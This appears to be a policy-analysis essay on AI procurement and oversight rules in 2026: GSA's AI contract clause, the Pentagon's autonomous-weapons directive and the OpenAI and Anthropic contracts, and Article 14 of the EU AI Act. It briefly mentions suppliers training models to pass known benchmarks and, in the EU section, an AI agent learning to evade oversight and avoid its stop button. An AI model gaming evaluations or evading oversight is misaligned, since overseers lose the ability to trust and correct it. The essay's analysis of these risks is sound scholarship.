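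In June GSA added a written-notice requirement and a cap on these costs, but left the cap's percentage blank for the contracting officer to fill in. It also agreed to disclose test data or methods when an agency used them to justify ending a contract. ACT replied that this was too late, because companies would learn how the government had judged them only once it was trying to terminate. It said they couldn't tell beforehand whether their models were performing as expected, and that each agency might interpret the principles differently. ACT predicted that suppliers would raise their prices to cover the risk and that small firms would be less willing to bid.

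Suppose an agency uses an AI judge to look for ideological content, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers. A model that never produces such content would still get about 30 flags in 1,000 answers. It would pass if the agency allowed 50 flags and fail if it allowed 20. A supplier that knows neither the limit nor the judge's error rate can't predict whether its model will pass, and improving the model won't necessarily help.

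ACT acknowledged that suppliers might train their models to pass a test they had seen. As a compromise, it proposed that the government give each supplier a "high-level and immutable description" of the benchmarks at signing, and give any supplier that failed a reasonable period to fix the problem before terminating the contract.

This would work like a driving test, in which candidates know what counts as a serious fault but not which route they will drive. An agency could publish the topics, the number of questions, the scoring rule and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. The weak part of the proposal is "immutable", because a description fixed for the life of a long contract would become outdated, just as a named benchmark does. The agency could instead let the description change once a year, with notice.

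The final clause kept GSA's right to test, with the same four named subjects. Will didn't report any duty to publish a pass mark in advance. The clause capped suppliers' decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so terminating an $8 million order could cost a supplier at most $2 million in decommissioning. Suppliers also lost some protection against suspension. The June text let the government suspend a model until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed performance issues, whereas the final text lets it do so "at any time".

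### "Unbiased AI principles"

The principles come from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025 that requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow them. In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which explained how agencies should apply the principles. In the March draft, the first principle required the AI to be truthful when users asked for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that didn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example.

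In June, GSA dropped the example but made this part stricter, requiring suppliers to ensure compliance rather than make "commercial efforts". The Coalition objected that no available model could guarantee truthful answers, because all of them sometimes produce false statements. A requirement to be truthful is much clearer than a requirement to make reasonable efforts, but every supplier would have broken it almost immediately. The clearer wording would therefore have given officials more arbitrary power than the vague wording, because they could have chosen which suppliers to punish.

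ACT criticised the ban on "intentionally" introducing ideological judgments through the selection of training data, arguing that virtually all LLMs would violate it because every developer chooses its data intentionally. This argument overstates the problem, because a company can choose data deliberately without meaning to promote a political view. ACT's point about small firms that build on downloadable models was stronger, since those firms can't audit the choices someone else made in training.

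The final clause no longer contains the list of principles or the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the LLM prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Grammatically, the same sentence also makes the contractor the one who "must acknowledge uncertainty" when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, although GSA presumably meant the model. It is also unclear whether reasonable efforts are enough for this duty or whether the second "must" makes it absolute.

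A reseller that wanted to do the minimum could add an instruction telling the model to be objective and admit uncertainty, test the model on 200 factual questions and keep the results. Whether this is reasonable would depend on what comparable suppliers do, and there was little practice to compare when the clause took effect. A developer that trains its own model can do far more than a reseller, so the same clause could fairly require more of it.

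The final version was received fairly warmly despite its vague wording. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its headline from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar who had doubted whether contracts were a good way to make AI policy. She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the final version a better balance because it left less room for political misuse. He still worried that an administration with a political agenda could interpret "objectivity" broadly and pressure a supplier.

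GSA couldn't drop the principles entirely while the executive order remained in force. The clause no longer lists them, but agencies may still ask a supplier for documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles". The supplier presumably has to look for their meaning in the executive order, which a president could revoke, as happened with the order that defined red teaming.

The final clause still allows the government to test for "unsolicited ideological content." If an official asks for a history of a dam and the model mentions the villages that the reservoir flooded, readers could disagree about whether this is relevant history or an unrequested political point. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. She supported testing models for bias but feared that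 officials could label whatever they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the company. The final clause requires less of suppliers than the June draft did, but its most disputed word can still influence how the government judges them.

### The comments that changed the text

The clearest improvement concerned the term "government usage context", which GSA's March draft didn't define. Under that draft, the government owned the data that the AI produced, except for technical records, such as token counts and processing times, that contained neither government data nor "government usage context".

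The missing definition mattered because records that are harmless individually can reveal a lot in combination. An outsider would learn very little from a log showing that an office sent 4,000 words to a chatbot at 2 a.m., but a month of logs might show that the sanctions office's use tripled in the week before an announcement, from which a competitor or a foreign government could learn something.

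At the July session, Tillipman proposed asking whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could draw that conclusion even if no single record revealed it. GSA's final definition, which came 76 days later, uses nearly the same criteria. It covers records that exist because the government used the LLM and that, alone or together, reveal how the government operates or reasonably support a "material inference" about its nonpublic activities. Lawyers can still dispute what "material" and "reasonably" mean, but they now have a shared test for a phrase that was previously undefined.

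Other changes also followed commenters' requests fairly closely, but several of them often asked for the same thing, so it is hard to tell whose comment persuaded GSA.

| Complaint about the June draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| "Government usage context" has no definition (Tillipman) | Defined, with a test close to the one she proposed |
| Suppliers must report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours (Coalition) | They must report only a material violation |
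| The definition of a supplier's own material leaves out work it develops independently after the award (Coalition) | The definition includes independently developed material |
| Duties depend on a company's role in making the model (Nvidia) | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| The liability cap is blank (Coalition) | 25% of the affected order |
| Suppliers can't find out in advance how the government will judge their models (ACT) | No reported change |

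Most of these changes are commercial, settling who owns something, who pays or which companies the duties apply to. Large technology companies had a similar agenda. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) listed the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the unbiased AI principles among the main objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. The civil-liberties groups also focused on the principles, naming them as a key concern in a joint letter. Their success on the principles is the main exception to the commercial pattern.

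The form of the comments probably helped. The Coalition went through the draft paragraph by paragraph, quoting words it disliked and offering replacements, so GSA's staff could often adopt an idea with little extra work. Tillipman also offered a nearly ready-to-use test. Human oversight needed a similarly specific proposal. A commenter could have proposed requiring the supplier to show, in a trial with planted errors, that officials using the summaries catch more mistakes than officials without them. The agency would have had to share the work, since a supplier can't decide how many claims a clerk handles in a day.

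Industry didn't get everything it wanted. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026) asked GSA to fix duties it considered unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download although the training data and code stay private. The final clause exempts fully open models, whose data and code are also public, from having foreign-control requirements passed down to them, but it doesn't exempt open-weight models. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw "many improvements" in the final text but thought that parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

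At least one safety duty appears in all three versions. The supplier must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its output more biased. In the final text this applies to a "material change that materially increases" bias, decreases safeguards or degrades performance. Because the change itself must be material as well as its effect, a supplier might argue that a one-line edit to the model's instructions doesn't count, even if it removes an important safeguard. That argument would fail under the definition GSA proposed in June, which covered any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. But ACT had criticized that definition as far too broad, since almost any software update could qualify.

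### How settled the final text is

PSC filed its first comments on 20 March, so seven months passed between detailed public criticism and a binding text. That is short compared with the seven-year average of the state contracts that Kim and Kesari studied. But GSA had an easier task than an agency repairing an old clause, because no supplier had yet priced the March wording into a contract or built compliance procedures around it.

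This advantage shrinks as more contracts include the clause. According to Wiley, GSA planned to add it in Refresh 34 of the Multiple Award Schedule, due on 6 November. Once suppliers across the schedule have accepted the clause, GSA will have to modify their contracts again to correct a term. By then, if Edelman's account of employment law applies here, suppliers' own procedures may have come to define "reasonable efforts".

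The final clause is still only a class deviation, which remains in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal rule. GSA has promised to take public comment on that rule but had set no dates as of early October. The rulemaking would be another chance to fix the oversight paragraph. In the meantime, GSA could also change the clause by amending the deviation. Being able to act quickly helped GSA fix "government usage context", but it would also make loosening a safeguard just as easy.

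Agencies that buy AI outside GSA's contracts don't have to use the clause. A common text for the whole government would have to come from the FAR Council. In late October, industry and legal experts were urging the Council to set standards for AI in procurement, Federal News Network reported.

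## Human judgment over weapons: a Pentagon directive enters AI contracts

Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department wrote for its own staff. It became relevant to an AI contract in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military work. The contract's limit on weapons depends on what department policy requires. The contract and the court papers discussed below call the department the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for it.

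### What the directive asks for

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required weapons to be "designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. It doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, or whether someone must exercise it at launch, before each shot or somewhere in between. Other provisions are more concrete. They require controls that trained operators can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

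Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says the phrase doesn't require "manual human 'control'" of a weapon, but broader involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use one. A person could study the area and launch a weapon that then finds and attacks targets by itself. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon supports this reading, since it covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If "appropriate" judgment meant approving every target, the directive would ban the weapons it regulates.

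The US government defended the flexibility in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. If six missiles flying at 300 metres a second appear 20 kilometres from a destroyer, the crew has about 67 seconds before they hit. An operator who took 15 seconds to approve each interception would need 90 seconds, so two missiles would arrive before she had approved a response to them. The useful judgment comes earlier, when the captain decides to switch the defences to automatic.

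The same wording covers a drone that searches for enemy vehicles for two hours. Its commander may have checked the search area carefully at launch, but a school bus could enter it an hour later. Careful officers could disagree about whether the commander's judgment was still "appropriate" at that point.

The directive leaves such questions to senior officials. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the January revision of the directive, requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development. A similar group of three must approve them again before troops use them. At this second review, they must verify that tests, training and controls have shown that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment. They must also confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the military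 need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the review.

A loosely defined term can work well when a named person interprets it, but outsiders can't tell how strictly these reviewers do so. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive.

### The 2023 revision

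*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the revision as the first major update in a decade. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 text. An official quoted in the department's announcement called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The central phrase stayed the same, but some of the provisions around it changed.

| | 2012 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Design must allow "appropriate levels" | The same |
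| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles, but not by targeting people | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment targets only |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lose contact | Must not choose new targets | No separate rule, but a weapon designed to do this would count as autonomous |
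| Urgent waiver | Can't cover the legal review | No such exception, though the armed services have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews |
| AI | No specific provisions | Must follow the department's ethical principles for AI |

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, including the phrase about judgment. After ten years of working with the phrase, the department could have added examples or named the stages at which someone must exercise judgment. But it had also publicly defended the phrase's flexibility, so officials kept the phrase at least partly because they wanted it, which makes this a doubtful case of lock-in.

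### The words OpenAI published

OpenAI released part of its contract on 28 February 2026. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the AI system "for all lawful purposes", a licence similar to that in GSA's March draft clause. The contract also bars the system from "independently" directing autonomous weapons, but only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". The system also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules. The contract then cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

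OpenAI's summary is stricter than the contract. It unconditionally lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's "red lines", but the contract bans this use only where another rule requires human control.

After public criticism, the parties added language on 2 March about surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. The published amendment did not change the weapons clause.

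That clause depends on "human control", whereas the directive requires judgment. The directive comes closest to requiring control in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, in which an operator keeps control over the choice of targets. But the definition only classifies weapons, and the department may also build autonomous ones.

Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones to search 50 square kilometres for enemy artillery. The drones transmit pictures to an OpenAI model in a data centre, which picks out the targets. What the clause permits depends on what "control" means:

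| How the military uses the model | Only what a rule expressly calls "control" | The directive's "judgment" | Approval of each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves every strike | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| The commander sets the area, a two-hour limit and the type of target; the drones attack whatever the model picks | Permitted | Permitted, if reviewers find the judgment "appropriate" | Prohibited |
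| The model decides by itself when and where to send the drones | Permitted by the clause, though contrary to the directive | Prohibited | Prohibited |

If the clause applies only to rules that use the word "control", it has almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that leave a clause without effect. If "control" means approval of each target, the clause bans the model from directing any autonomous weapon. That reading would match OpenAI's red line, but it would make the condition about what law or policy requires pointless. Reading "control" as the directive's "judgment" fits the text best, and it permits the two-hour hunt.

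On this reading, the clause mostly repeats a policy the department already had to follow. It does add a remedy, because OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. But OpenAI would first have to learn of the breach and then persuade others that the commander's judgment had not been "appropriate".

The other words in the clause are no better defined. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the department's definitions need updating because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. "Independently" is also open to interpretation. If the model produces a list of 300 targets overnight and an officer signs it in ten minutes, the model has arguably not directed anything independently. The directive may not help either, because it covers only weapon systems, and software that only writes lists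 might not count as one.

### Does the contract fix the 2023 rules?

OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to weapons and surveillance rules "as they exist today", so that its models would remain subject to current standards even if the government relaxed them. In its June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

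Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording doesn't do what OpenAI says it does. They read a licence for "all lawful purposes" as referring to the law at the time of use, not at the time of signing. They rely partly on supervening illegality, the principle that nobody can enforce a promise once a later law forbids it. In 1871 an American railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle their injury claims. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the railway could stop honouring the Mottleys' passes.

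Howard and Versweyveld's closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the government itself had made the contracts. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress withdrew the treatment in 1989, and the merged banks became insolvent. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", which Howard and Versweyveld compare with "consistent with applicable law" in OpenAI's contract. They read the decision as holding that such words cover future laws.

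Howard and Versweyveld also note that the excerpt OpenAI published has no freezing clause, which would fix the law at a particular date. Such clauses are found mainly in international investment agreements. They doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government. They acknowledge that the unpublished part of the contract might contain one, but think it unlikely that OpenAI would have left out its best evidence.

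The precedents are weaker support than they first appear. In the Mottleys' case, the new law prohibited the railway from keeping its promise. If the Pentagon relaxes its directive, it will still be free to apply the 2023 rules to OpenAI's models. A contract can set a stricter limit than the law, as when a driver promises a car-hire firm not to exceed 50 miles an hour on a road where the limit is 70. In *Winstar*, the banks won because the Supreme Court held that the government had accepted the risk that the accounting rules would change, and was therefore liable for breach of contract. Congress remained free to change the rules, but the government could have to pay for the consequences.

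The government could therefore have made OpenAI a binding promise about the 2023 rules, but Howard and Versweyveld have a stronger case that it did not. The contract cites a dated version of the directive only in the sentence about testing. The sentence that limits the use of the model mentions "Department policy" without a date, and a court might infer that the drafters knew how to specify an edition and chose not to. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said publicly that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Her statement, made for one party after the signing, would probably carry little weight unless the department had shared that intention.

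Howard and Versweyveld also argue that the dated sentence only describes the directive and creates no duty. This is less convincing, because "must undergo" ordinarily expresses an obligation. If the revised directive weakened the testing rules, OpenAI could fairly argue that the 2023 requirement still applied to its models.

The precedents also concern statutes, while the weapons clause depends heavily on a policy that the Pentagon, one of the parties, wrote and can change without asking Congress. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who concluded that the department had promised little more than to obey the law and its own policies, and that it can change those policies "whenever it wants".

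The same fact could also help OpenAI. The government is generally not liable when its "public and general" acts disrupt its contracts. A banking statute clearly qualifies, but a directive that governs one department's weapons is harder to describe that way. OpenAI could argue that a party shouldn't escape a promise by rewriting its own instructions. The argument is reasonable, but it helps only if the department promised to keep to the 2023 policy.

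### Technical limits instead of words

Mulligan's main defence was that critics paid too much attention to the contract. In a LinkedIn post quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026), she wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses". The meaning of "human control" hardly matters if the model refuses to choose targets. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so they can't run aboard a drone. It keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (smaller models that monitor the main one and may block some requests). OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government.

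This is a better answer than the one about dated laws, but it has gaps. According to Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the identification, tracking and analysis before a strike happens in the cloud anyway. The 20 drones in the example need only a radio link. A classifier may also lack the context it needs. A request to rank 40 vehicles by how closely they resemble artillery looks the same whether an officer or a drone's software will act on the answer.

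The White House has since made technical limits harder to keep. NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the approval condition applies to the whole list or only to modifications. If it applies to the whole list, OpenAI may keep a classifier that the department has approved, but if it applies only to modifications, even an approved classifier might be forbidden because it prevents use. The memorandum doesn't rewrite existing contracts, but it orders contract terminations, and a company that kept such controls might risk one.

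### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had asked for plainer limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. The military had used Claude under a usage policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept use "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

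Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Some of the surveillance he feared might be legal, so a promise to act lawfully would not have covered his concern.

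These limits were clearer than OpenAI's because they didn't depend on other rules, although "lethal autonomous warfare" has borderline cases too, such as a ship's automatic defences shooting down a crewed aircraft. Anthropic also had less power to enforce its limits. The court found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", because the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the department used the model.

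Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

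Anthropic brought two court cases because the department had designated it under two statutes, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). It challenged one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict, and favoured the government.

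Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued the department could simply have declined to buy Claude. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, observed that the department had invoked a rarely used supply-chain law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply-chain statute. The court stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. It did not rule that the Pentagon should have accepted the two restrictions, nor did it decide what they meant.

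The Washington court upheld the other designation in September, so Anthropic's victory in California was only partial. In the California case, the government had assumed in its risk assessment that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivery. It later backed away from this argument, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access.

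The government's argument about access is still awkward for OpenAI, whose best answer to its critics is that it keeps control of its safety stack and can update it. The government has shown no sign of treating OpenAI as a risk, and a supplier that cooperates may never face the argument. But a company negotiating now has reason to worry about relying on either contractual limits or technical control. Anthropic's designation came after it insisted on plain contractual limits, and the argument about access could make technical control look like a risk too.

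### Waivers, reports and the next defence bill

Congress has focused on learning how the department uses the directive. Basumallik and colleagues describe three duties that Congress added in successive defence acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

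A waiver under the 2023 text removes the senior review but not the requirement to design for human judgment. A drone that uses an OpenAI model would still have to allow "appropriate" judgment, but troops could use it without verification by the three officials who normally check this. The committees would learn of the waiver under Section 1061, but the section doesn't require anyone to tell the supplier. It also doesn't require a second notice if the department extends the waiver beyond the period it first expected, a gap that Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close.

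The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act, completed on 10 June, goes much further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft keeps the familiar phrase but extends the duty to what people do, as well as what the design allows. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control through a fail-safe, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. An auditor could check most of these requirements without deciding what "appropriate" means.

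The draft would also put the review process into law, create a record of failures and near misses, and ban the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The department's operational testing office would have to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft doesn't directly address waivers. The House version is looser. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

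Congress had apparently not finished the defence authorization bill by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited it by its Senate number, S. 4784. That month, governments at the UN decided to draft international rules on autonomous weapons.

If the Senate's provisions become law, they could give OpenAI's clause more content, because a statute that requires a means of manual control fits the phrase "requires human control" much better than the 2023 directive does. On Howard and Versweyveld's reading, the contract would automatically include the stricter rule, but on OpenAI's own reading, the clause would still refer to the rules as they stood in February 2026. The Pentagon would have to obey the new statute either way, but on the second reading OpenAI might be unable to treat a violation of it as a breach of the weapons clause.

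## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and its technical standards

Like the Pentagon's weapons directive, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a rule about design. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or support medical diagnosis. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must build them so that people can oversee them. EU legislators wrote one article for all these uses and left the details to technical standards. They postponed the duty when the standard on oversight ran late.

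### What Article 14 requires

The measures must suit a system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
2. "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
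3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

An inspector could check most of the last two items in an afternoon by overriding a recommendation and pressing the stop button. The first three are much harder to inspect because they depend on what the overseer knows and notices.

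The item on automation bias is unusual because few laws name a psychological effect. But the provider only has to help people stay aware of the bias, not to show that they resist it, and someone who knows about automation bias can still approve a wrong answer. A provider doing the minimum could print "This system can make mistakes" at the top of every screen. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should stop at awareness when much of the bias comes from the system's design and the conditions in which people use it.

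Article 14 sets one numerical requirement, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The article's clearest rule can therefore be set aside in the fields where it may matter most, since a false match there can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

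### Who has to make oversight work

Article 14 lets a provider build oversight measures into the system, list measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but may otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

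Suppose the instructions for a benefits tool require a trained caseworker to review every recommendation. The benefits office assigns one trained caseworker, who has full authority to overrule the tool but receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 72 seconds for each. The provider has identified a sensible measure, and the office has appointed a qualified person. The office may have failed to give her "the necessary support", but neither article contains a figure that would settle the question, and the provider can reasonably reply that it doesn't control the office's rota.

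Some deployers do less than this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding, but it matches the pattern Edelman found in employment law, where having a named office came to count as compliance.

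### The request for a standard

CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, are developing Article 14 into requirements an engineer can test, through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022), written while the Act was still a proposal, already included human oversight. The Commission made the formal request in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and in June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks later.

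The request's section on human oversight is two sentences long and requests specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. An earlier passage refers readers to this section for oversight requirements for particular sectors or uses, but the section contains none.

The Commission asked for much more on accuracy than on human oversight. Standards must require providers to choose accuracy measures, measure their systems reliably and declare the levels they reach. The Commission didn't set a figure, so a provider may declare 85% or 99%, provided it has measured that level. The request contains no similar instruction for the share of errors that overseers catch.

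Two general passages could still lead the committee either to include specific oversight requirements or to omit them. Standards must include tests and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable", so drafters who find oversight hard to measure could decide that the instruction doesn't apply. Standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings and not necessarily the latest research. Decades of psychological research have firmly established that automation bias exists, but it is less clear which screen designs or work schedules reduce it, so a cautious committee could leave such measures out.

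### What the draft contains

JTC 21 first planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), an entry from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. The committee later split it into three parts, with oversight as Part 3. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed all three as under development. The German edition of the oversight draft was published on 7 August 2026, more than eleven months after the Commission's deadline. The German comment period closed on 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

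After the enquiry, the drafters must address the comments, and the standards bodies hold a formal vote. The Commission must then check the published standard and cite it. Only then does a provider that follows the standard gain the presumption of conformity. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so if the work runs much later, the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

DIN sells the draft from €105.20, and the free preview shows only the table of contents, but even those headings are more specific than Article 14. One is "reaction timeframe", which suggests that a provider must consider how quickly a person would have to step in. Another is "overload and conflict", which may apply to the caseworker with 400 files. The draft distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and watching continuously. It has separate functional requirements for disregarding,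 overriding and reversing an output, and for reaching a safe state.

Another clause covers cases where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible. This will matter for AI agents, which may complete a dozen steps before anyone has read the first. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which maps the draft standards onto agents, identifies a further risk that reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches an agent to evade oversight. A stop button is of little use if the agent has learned to avoid situations in which someone would press it.

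Most of the headings refer to functions that the system must have, instructions, training material and technical records. Clause 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias", concerns evidence about people. It could require the provider to give typical users realistic cases, some with wrong answers, and record how many they catch. It could also require much less, such as a questionnaire showing that users know what automation bias is. The clause begins on page 21 of the draft, as do the clause before it and the two after it, so it is short and probably has room for a requirement and a few conditions but not for a detailed test method. The rules for biometric identification run over three pages and include "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", which would help define what "separately" means in practice in the two-person check.

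*AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for the draft standard from the British standards body BSI, describes it as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The Commission's request covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 and two related provisions, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. Even if a provider followed every clause of the standard, the benefits office using its system could still give a caseworker 400 files a day.

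### The delay

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The legislators' reasons included delays in the standards and in the appointment of national authorities. They did not change the wording of Article 14.

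Waiting for the standard is defensible, because a company that redesigned its product in early 2026 to provide "effective" oversight might have had to redesign it again once the standard defined the word. But the delay also means that the most detailed European law on human oversight will not bind anyone until more than three years after the Act entered into force in August 2024. Guidance has filled some of the gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide that explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

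Systems already on the market get further relief. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it may keep selling identical copies after the December deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to leave a poor oversight screen alone, because redesigning it might subject the product to all the requirements. This incentive comes mostly from an ordinary grace period rather than Article 14's vagueness, and the grace period could preserve weak practice more effectively than any vague term.

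Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if a system's design never changes.

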